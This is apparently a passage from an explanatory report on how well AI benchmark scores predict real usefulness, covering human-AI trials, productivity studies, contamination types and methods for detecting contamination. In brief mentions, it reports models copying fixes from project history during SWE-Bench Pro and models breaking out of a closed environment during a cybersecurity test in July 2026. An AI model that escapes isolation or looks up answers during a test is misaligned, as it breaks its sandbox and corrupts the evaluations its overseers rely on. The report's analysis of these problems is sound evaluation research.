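The researchers gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the last group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

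When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

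In transcripts of their conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average, down from 94.9% without users. One reason was that users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message lacked important facts, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

The second loss was larger. Users named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were right. Users' final lists contained 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been almost as accurate.

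The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The three models also come out in a different order depending on the measure.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentions one to the user | Relevant conditions in the user's answer (95% interval) |
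|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| None (control) | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Of the three models, Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best at mentioning a relevant condition to users, but its users gave the worst written answers. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. With only three models, the trial can't show whether higher-scoring models generally help people more, but it shows that a model's score when tested alone can be a very poor guide to how well people will do with it.

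Bean and colleagues checked whether two common kinds of benchmark would have predicted this. From MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, they picked 236 questions that matched the scenarios. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with users' accuracy, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

They also had a language model play the patient, much as τ-bench has one play the customer. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their success rate in each scenario was unrelated to people's. The actions they chose were only weakly related to people's choices, and were usually right in all ten attempts at a scenario or wrong in all ten. A simulated customer or patient may test whether a model can hold a conversation, but the simulated patients here didn't reproduce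 the ways people misunderstand conversations.

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, so current models might do better, for example by asking for missing symptoms. The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario and were not ill themselves. A frightened patient might read the answers more or less carefully. But the control group worked under the same conditions, so the artificial setting doesn't by itself explain why that group did better.

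### Microsoft's simulated patients

Two years later, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported a much more favourable result for medical AI. It accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system asks questions about a case, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

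This simulated-case benchmark is better than a licensing exam because the system has to work out which facts it needs. But simulated cases are easier to work with than patients. When the system asks the right question, it gets a usable answer, whereas participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms and misread advice.

The physicians' side of the comparison has limits too. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, points out that specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases, while the study's physicians were generalists working alone. Blanco (2026), in *MAI-DxO de Microsoft*, puts the number of hard cases at 304 and reports that physicians without books or the internet got only 22% right. Scores were 14 points higher with reference materials. The 83% doesn't show how much those physicians would have gained from using MAI-DxO.

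Earlier research suggests that AI may improve people's work less than expected. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the people using it.

The Oxford trial measured how much 2024 models helped members of the public, and Microsoft's study measured the capability of a 2026 system, so both results can be right. Microsoft's design is more useful to a hospital that wants to send cases straight to an AI system, and Oxford's to one that wants to give its patients a chatbot. Neither study establishes whether patients end up healthier. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about Microsoft's simulation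 and reports that the company is planning a study in a hospital.

### Professionals with weaker and stronger models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) is the most direct test of whether people do better work with better models. In the study, 300 professional translators did 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 language models or with none. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as skilled ones.

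Merali's second *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* paper (2025) extended the method to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. The tasks, such as evaluating a vendor's contract or analysing a marketing experiment, took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for work graded 5 or higher.

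Access to any of the models raised base pay per minute by about 81%, equivalent to finishing in a little over half the time. Average grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Having a newer model made much less difference than having one at all. Each year of later release was associated with about 8% less time per task. That may be an overestimate, because Merali assigned the group without AI a release date of November 2022, so part of the 8% may come from having a model at all. The effect of training compute alone was about 6% per tenfold increase, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.31).

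The gains also varied by type of task. On analysis and writing tasks, each year of model progress was associated with 10.7% less time. On "agentic" tasks, which involve several steps with other software, the reduction was 4.8% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants had only a text chatbot, so current agents would probably do better on agentic tasks.

The quality of people's work averaged a grade of about 4.35 whichever model they used. Merali also had models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and the same kind of experts graded the results. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute. The weakest models got 3.3 to 3.7 and the best averaged more than 6, so people improved on the weakest models' answers but did worse than the strongest models did alone.

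The bonus started at a grade of 5, so users of the strongest models could often have doubled their pay by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Merali concludes that they made good answers worse by editing them. They may also have given the model incomplete instructions, as participants in the Oxford trial did, or asked it for help with only part of the task. Because they were paid per task, they also had a reason to finish quickly. The models' solo scores did not predict the quality of what people produced, even though they came from the same tasks and grading as the users' scores and so matched the job about as closely as a benchmark can.

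Better models did improve the quality of the translators' work. A translator can paste in a whole text and correct what comes back, which leaves less room for a bad request. Even in the second experiment, people with newer models seem to have finished somewhat sooner. A buyer could reasonably expect a higher-scoring model to help staff at least a little more, but not in proportion to the difference in scores.

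All of these trials measure performance while people have the tool. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should also test what users can do afterwards without it. A student who finishes an exercise faster with AI may learn less from the exercise, and a trial that ends there would measure only the time saved.

### Firms and the economy

If AI makes many workers faster, economic statistics should eventually show it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Both figures measure the effects of spending and exclude productivity gains. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone finds its models useful. Furman believes that small productivity gains are beginning,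 but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, so it can't reflect the models released since then.

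One explanation is slow adoption. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A rough estimate of the economy-wide gain, using a formula that Merali takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) times labour's share of costs (57%) times the saving on each task. An 81% rise in output per minute saves about 45% of the labour, so the gain would be about 5% if everyone used AI for every task it can affect. If they used it for a tenth of those tasks, the gain would be about 0.5%, which is easy to miss in productivity data.

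Merali projects a gain of about 20% over the next decade, which seems too high. The calculation uses the projected 175% rise in productivity in place of the cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A 175% rise in productivity cuts the cost of a task by about 64%, and using that figure would lower the projected gain to about 7%.

Another explanation is that firms have to change other things before they benefit. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the internet let companies reorganise their supply chains and find customers and workers more easily. He also quotes a wrong prediction from 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Until a firm reorganises, speeding up one stage of work may just create a backlog at the next. Liao and colleagues warn that this could happen in science, and it would fit Anthropic's trial, where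 researchers started more projects without submitting more papers.

The statistics may also miss some of the benefit. GDP mostly counts what people buy, so it largely leaves out free help with a tax form or a homework problem, and it measures improvements in quality poorly. In Anthropic's trial, 39% of researchers with free access used AI for robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under different assumptions, compared with 28% of the control group. Better-checked papers would be an improvement that a count of papers would not measure.

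All of these explanations could be true even if benchmarks measure models' abilities accurately, but the models may also be less useful than their scores suggest. As the tests of paid work showed, a model can improve for a long time before anyone can rely on it to do a whole task. Data on individual firms could help separate the explanations. If slow adoption is the main cause, the firms that use AI most should already be more productive than they would have been without it. If firms need to reorganise first, even those heavy users will show little gain until they have done so. If the problem is measurement, their customers or staff should notice improvements that don't appear in the accounts.

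## How does unknown training data distort scores?

Models may also be less useful than their scores suggest because their training data included the test, or something very like it. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train models on much of the public internet. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that for most models there are no public figures on how much the training data overlaps with the tests.

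Training on a benchmark's own answers makes scores more misleading than training on similar problems does. Memorised answers don't help a model solve new problems, but training on similar problems may make it better at solving that kind of problem.

### Five ways for a model to get help

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by the safeguards each one defeats. To see how they differ, suppose a law firm writes its own test for AI models, with questions about court cases.

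| Type | How the model gets help | Safeguard that fails | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Someone posts the questions online, perhaps reworded or translated | Filters for matching text, if the wording has changed | Keeping the test private |
| Derivative | The questions stay private, but the rulings behind them are on the web | Keeping the test private | Unpublished sources, or questions that combine several sources |
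| Temporal | A question asks how a pending appeal will end, and the training data includes the later ruling | Unpublished sources | Asking only about events after the training cutoff |
| Distributional | The cases are new but follow a template the model has practised thousands of times | Writing questions after the training cutoff | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, and reporting how the score changes |
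| Acquired | The model finds the ruling on the web during the test | All of the above | Cutting off outside access and reading the model's logs |

Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if keeping the test private would have prevented it, and derivative if it would have happened anyway. A translated copy of a test question is therefore still direct contamination.

In acquired contamination, a model finds answers during the test rather than in its training data. The models that copied fixes from a project's history on SWE-Bench Pro did this. Isolating models is meant to prevent it, but isolation can fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment, although accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

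### What exposure adds to a score

Let p be a model's true success rate, e the share of test items it has seen, and s its success rate on those items. If the seen items are as hard as the others, then

score = (1 − e)p + es

If a model has a true success rate of 50% but saw 30% of the test items in training and gets 95% of those right, it scores 63.5% (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 95%). A reader who sees only that score can't work out the true rate, because the same score would fit a model that saw none of the items and has a true rate of 63.5%, or one that saw half of them and has a true rate of 32%.

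The inflation is e(s − p), so it shrinks as models improve. With the same exposure, a model with a true rate of 80% gains 4.5 points and scores 84.5%. If both models have seen the same items, their ranking stays the same, but the gap between them falls from 30 points to 21. If only the weaker model has seen them, its true rate is 50% but it scores 63.5%, higher than an unexposed model with a true rate of 60%.

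The formula overstates the inflation if the model has mostly seen easy items. If it could have solved 80% of the seen items anyway, seeing them would add 4.5 points instead of 13.5. But the formula could also understate the inflation, because it assumes that seeing some items doesn't help the model solve the rest, and there is now evidence against that.

### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

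In February 2026, OpenAI said it was abandoning SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and because models had memorised parts of the benchmark. To check for memorisation, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

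All three models had memorized details of some of the tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a four-line fix had changed, and quoted a comment in the code word for word. Given a fragment of another task's description, GPT-5.2 supplied the exact condition that the developer had added.

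OpenAI published examples but no count, so its results don't provide a value for e. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which gives a rough clue to the size of the effect. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the score on this 500-task benchmark. The true figure could be lower if some were good guesses, or higher if memory also helped on ordinary tasks.

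Much of this contamination would count as derivative, because the bug reports and fixes were public before SWE-bench existed. Keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented this. Training on Django's history also has some benefit for users, since many of them work with Django, but that history doesn't include fixes for bugs that haven't been found yet.

The same check on SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

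### Reworded and translated copies

Researchers can directly measure how much contamination inflates scores by deliberately training a model on test questions. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) trained four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then gave them the English test. Mistral's model rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, and the other three gained about 3 to 10 points. Checks designed for English text mostly failed to detect the contamination.

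Mistral's model still got 31% of the questions wrong after training on a translation of every one, so the 95% in the earlier example is too high for this kind of exposure. Part of the gain may have come from extra training, since the models trained on more translated test questions were also trained on more questions overall. Results were mixed on a second benchmark, which supplies a passage containing the answer, and Mistral's model did very badly on it after full exposure.

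These researchers knew what was in their models' training data because they had put it there. Nobody outside the developer knows what a commercial model was trained on, but the open model Olmo 3 has public training data. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best of the standard filters would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

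One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is another function that does the same thing. Many programming courses include this exercise, so learning it from one is hardly cheating. A filter that removed every such duplicate would also have to remove much of what beginners learn. Easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have a duplicate. Models might have solved many of these anyway, so exposure may raise scores less than the simple formula predicts.

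To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the half with no duplicates in the training data. In a more realistic test, they mixed duplicates into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how common duplicates naturally are. The unseen half still gained 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two versions of Qwen. If the unseen items in the earlier calculation also gained 10 points, the model would score 70.5% instead of 63.5%.

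Training on passages that merely resembled MuSR items barely changed the scores. Scores on a related benchmark of detective stories didn't improve either, which suggests that the models had become better at MuSR and not at reasoning in general. But this is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective stories. The search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's actual training data, so the 10 to 11 points show how much duplicates could raise a score, not how much they have raised any published one.

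### Old tests and fresh equivalents

Another way to measure inflation is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores, as researchers did for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems with answers and numbers of steps similar to those in GSM8K. Other people asked to pick the new problem out of a group of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. If a model did worse on GSM1k, it was probably not because the problems were harder.

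Scores were up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to drop more (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests memorisation. But Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it could do arithmetic, though not as well as its GSM8K score suggested.

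The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The inflation formula is consistent with this explanation, because when a model can already solve nearly every problem, p is close to s and exposure adds almost nothing to its score.

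This also limits how reassuring the result is. Memorising problems may not raise a leading model's score on grade-school arithmetic, but it could raise the score a lot on a test where the model solves only 30% of the problems. The comparison is also from mid-2024, so it doesn't cover any current model.

### Training on the test task

Training on the test task includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data and choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this malpractice, unlike training on a test's own questions.

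Researchers openly develop methods for matching training data to benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a program that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, so that developers can train on the top 10% of the text. For *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), researchers searched 1,535 practice tasks for agents for copies and paraphrases of 3,251 test items from benchmarks including Terminal-Bench and τ-bench's successor. A check like this guards against direct contamination, but it can't remove the advantage of practising the same kind of task.

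That advantage can be large. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models, adjusting for the computing power used in training, and found that models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model further training on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

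Their best evidence that the format matters comes from two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Testers normally score these by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models scored no better than older ones this way. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Memorised questions can't explain this, because the questions were the same both times. Removing the lettered options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead from 7 points to less than 1. The newer models therefore seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more, at a given level of computing power.

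An experiment can separate the effect of memorising a benchmark's questions from the effect of practising its format. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) trains one copy of a model on half of a benchmark and another copy on the other half. Both copies get the same practice with the format, so any difference in their scores on the first half should come from one copy having seen those questions.

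### Giving every model the same practice

Since developers will keep preparing models for tests, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving all models the same preparation before testing them. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Equal practice can change which models look best. Before it, Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for the computing power that went into them. Zhang and colleagues found that equal practice made rankings of 61 models agree more closely in 274 of 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau for Natural Questions Open, a question-answering test that had largely disagreed with the others,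 rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

The method takes more computation than ordinary testing, and it requires permission to train the model, which some commercial providers don't readily give. Many benchmarks have no suitable practice data, and the choice of data affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained a small mathematics model on four different practice sets and found that its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the set.

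Wang and Heckel therefore let models practise on the test's own questions without the answer key. A model first trains on one question with a known answer. It then attempts the other questions many times and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. To check that the models weren't just being fitted to particular questions, Wang and Heckel had them practise on half of a test, and the scores on the other half were almost as high.

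In published results, versions of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B given extra training in mathematical reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. That lead almost disappeared after every version was given practice training. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's solutions and kept its lead.

### Does practice create real skill?

A model's lead may have been real even if equal practice removes it. If one apprentice takes a welding course and another catches up by taking the same course, the course may have taught them both to weld. Similarly, the practice for GSM8K included hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples, from which the older models could have learned some mathematics. The evidence that newer models had mainly learned a format is much stronger for MMLU, where changing only the format made their lead disappear.

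Wang and Heckel's result is harder to attribute to new knowledge, because their models practised almost entirely without correct answers. The original model probably already had most of the ability and needed practice to show it. But for a buyer who won't train the model further, the prepared version is better at these problems, even if its developer exaggerates how much better it reasons.

Whether a gain in score makes a model more useful in practice depends on what the model learned and whether the work requires it. Few jobs require choosing between lettered options, but finding the cause of a bug is useful in most software work. One sign of real skill is a rise in scores on other tests of the same ability, written by different authors in a different format. A rise only on unseen items from the same benchmark, as with MuSR, is much weaker evidence.

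Gains in one field may not carry over to others. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that one model's score on MATH500 rose from 46.4% to 79.8% after reinforcement training, which rewards a model for successful answers. Its scores fell from 61.1% to 33.9% on a legal benchmark and from 26.6% to 2.5% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Guessing would score far higher than 2.5%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the form the grader expected, and may not have forgotten much medicine. Another model gained 5 points on MATH500, about 1 point on legal benchmarks and about 3 points on financial benchmarks.

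Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) argues that coding models improve faster at tasks like those in SWE-bench than at what most teams need, such as building a feature with the company's own libraries. The article gives no data for this, but a hypothetical example shows why it would matter. Suppose 30% of a firm's work is fixing reported bugs and 70% is building features, and targeted training raises a model's success rate from 60% to 80% on bugs but only from 40% to 42% on features. The model's score on a bug-fixing benchmark would rise by 20 points, while its success rate across the firm's work would rise by 7.4 points, to 53.4%. A rival model that succeeds on 75% of bugs and 47% of features would score 5 points lower on the benchmark but succeed on 55.4% of the firm's work.

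## Can outsiders tell whether a model has seen the test?

Outsiders could correct a score for contamination if they knew which test items were in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish this, so auditors look for traces that the items left in the model. Most detection methods need more access than customers get, and many companies' interfaces to closed models return only text, so auditors have few options.

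| Method | What the auditor needs | Possible with text replies alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | No |
| Likelihood tests | The probability of each token | No |
| Item-order test | The probability of each token | No |
| Prompting for recall | The model's replies | Yes |
| Changing familiar tasks | The model's replies | Yes |
| Canary string | A unique string in the test files, and the model's replies | Yes |
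| Watermark | A secret key, and the model's prediction at each token | Only if the developer runs the test |
| Activation probe | The model's weights, and matching unseen questions | No |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

### Text overlap and token probabilities

The most direct method is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. This can identify the document that leaked. Outsiders can do this for models with public training data, such as Olmo 3, but the search misses most reworded copies. The result also depends on how long a matching run has to be. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that two well-known studies used different minimum lengths, so their findings aren't directly comparable.

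Likelihood tests don't need the training data. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and training on a passage raises the probabilities of its tokens. One popular test, Min-K%, averages the probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a passage, because unseen text usually contains a few with very low probabilities. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), this works well on exact copies but less well on paraphrases.

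A model can also assign high probabilities to text it hasn't seen if the text is predictable, such as a question about the capital of France. Braun cites a study of open models with known training data in which such tests were barely better than chance at picking out the training documents. The models had seen most of those documents only about once.

### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions to get around this problem. Benchmark files list their questions in a fixed but usually arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should not give that order a higher probability than any other, however predictable the questions are.

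In the simplest version, the auditor joins the questions in their published order and computes the probability the model assigns to the whole text, then does the same for 99 random orders. If the published order has the highest probability, the p-value is 0.01, so a model that had not seen the test would produce this result one time in a hundred. To get stronger evidence with less computing, Oren and colleagues split the file into about 50 blocks, shuffle the questions within each block, and test whether the published order is more probable on average than the shuffled ones.

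They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after mixing ten test sets of up to about 1,000 questions into its training data. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. They also audited four popular open models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

Despite the paper's title, the method needs token probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, and many commercial interfaces don't return them. It also detects only exposure to the file in its published order. A model could have been trained on every question separately, from different web pages, without being detected. And if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example if the questions go from easy to hard, even a model that never saw the test may assign that order a higher probability than others.

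### Asking for what the model remembers

Outsiders can test a closed model by prompting it to recall benchmark material, because they need only its replies. OpenAI used this method to get three companies' models to reproduce details of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 questioned the models and could change its questions after each reply. In one case, it proposed a "memory game" with bonus points for the exact fix. It could also write the first words of the other model's answer, which not every interface allows.

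Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, may recite a test without being asked to. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four open base models questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example", and 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

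Qin and colleagues then recomputed the scores, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. But this doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest, because a model that has memorised a question may also be able to solve it. Their figures for GSM8K imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the recited questions correctly and about 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, the figures are about 99% and 97%. Either ERNIE could have answered most of the recited questions anyway, or it had also memorised many that it didn't recite.

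Reciting test items is usually strong evidence that a model has seen them. One exception is WinoGrande. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of it, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can often produce the second from the first. Failure to recite is only weak evidence that a model has not seen the test, and Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not establish that the training data was clean.

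A model's output can also reveal what it has seen. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, the list included the four ranges that the hidden tests check. The model stated hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An AI model counted these cases, and some rules may be guessable, since choirs have conventional ranges, but guessing is a less convincing explanation for the large difference between the two models. The researchers had to write the start of the model's reasoning to get these lists, but K3.1 Pro also stated hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while working normally, compared with 1 for K3.

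Another option is to change familiar tasks slightly and see whether the score drops. Qin and colleagues reran a test that makes such changes to 89 coding tasks, for example by requiring lowercase file names. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. This method works on any model, but scores could also drop because the changed tasks are harder, or because the models were trained on similar tasks but not on these.

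### Marks planted before publication

A benchmark maker can prepare for an audit by marking the benchmark's files. The simplest mark is a canary string, a long random code placed in every file. It is mainly meant to help developers find and remove those files. If a model can reproduce the code, some text containing it was in the training data.

That text may not have been the benchmark. The online post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduce the code from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, but blog posts about AI testing contain the same code. According to the post, Google filters out the text of benchmark questions instead of looking for canaries, so a Google model could reproduce the code without having been trained on the questions. Many benchmarks, including MMLU, have no canary.

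A watermark is harder to remove because it is in the wording of the questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a language model rephrases each question before release. For each token it writes, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green", and the model favours green tokens. The question still reads normally. For example, 73% of the tokens are green in the rephrased question "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?"

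To audit a model, the benchmark maker feeds it the questions, records which token it predicts at each position, and counts the green ones. A model that hasn't seen the test should predict green tokens about half the time. Over 10,000 positions, the expected count is 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so a count of 5,155 would have a p-value of about 0.001. Sander and colleagues trained small models with known amounts of contamination and got p-values below 0.001 when exposure had raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by only 5 points. For uncontaminated models, the p-values were near 0.5.

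A watermark can't help with benchmarks that are already public. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the test, and outsiders would have to trust the reported result.

### How often are audits right?

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three newer detection methods on 25 models. The methods were correct in only 201 (60%) of the 335 cases where the training data was known. All three need token probabilities.

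LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood measures to check whether a model predicts the suspect questions better than similar ones that were certainly not in its training data. In controlled tests on simple models trained in one stage, 28 of 32 outcomes were correct.

The method did worse on OLMo 2, which had gone through several stages of training. OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of GSM8K but not those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The method flagged the practice questions of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. It used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen comparison, and these probably differ from the practice questions in style or difficulty, which is called distribution shift. The method was right in 12 of the 18 cases, while declaring everything clean without running a test would have been right in 15.

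Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces unseen questions with imitations written by a small model. But a benchmark has too little text to train that model well, so the imitations are easy to tell from real questions, whether or not the audited model has seen the real ones. The method got 12 of 32 outcomes right with 2,000 texts per set, and 23 with much more data.

The third method, CoDeC, tests whether showing the model one question from a benchmark helps it predict another. This normally helps, but it may not if the model has memorised the benchmark. In the controlled setting, CoDeC flagged every dataset, including the half that the model had never seen.

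Results were also poor on medical models, which are general models that developers had trained further on medical questions. LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC together were right in 29 of 56 cases, about what guessing would achieve. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings and tested no models larger than 27 billion parameters, so careful tuning might do better. But an outsider who doesn't know whether a model has seen the test has no good way to tune a detector.

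Braun shows that distribution shift can easily mislead an audit. One popular collection for testing these methods contains Wikipedia passages from before and after the models' training cutoff. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart about 86% of the time from the text alone, without using the audited model. A detector could therefore appear to find memorised passages when it is only recognising older ones.

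### How many questions does an audit need?

Even without distribution shift, an audit may have too few items to detect contamination. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show that detectability depends on αd√m, where α is the share of items the model has seen, d is how far exposure shifts the auditor's signal on an item, in standard deviations, and m is the number of items. When αd√m is close to zero, the audit will flag a contaminated model hardly more often than a clean one. If the exposed share is halved, the auditor needs four times as many items to keep the same detectability.

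Suppose a model has seen 20% of a benchmark and exposure shifts the signal by 0.3 standard deviations. The average over all items then rises by only 0.06 (0.2 × 0.3). With 500 items the standard error is 1/√500, or about 0.045, so the expected rise is 1.34 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs 1.645. Its power, which is the chance that it detects the exposure, is

power = Φ(αd√m − 1.645)

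where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. That comes to about 38% for 500 items and 85% for 2,000.

These figures assume that the auditor knows the exact average for a clean model. In practice, the auditor has to estimate it from questions the model hasn't seen, which adds noise.

| Items in the benchmark | Power with a known clean baseline | Power with a baseline from equally many clean items |
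|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 11% |
| 500 | 38% | 24% |
| 2,000 | 85% | 60% |
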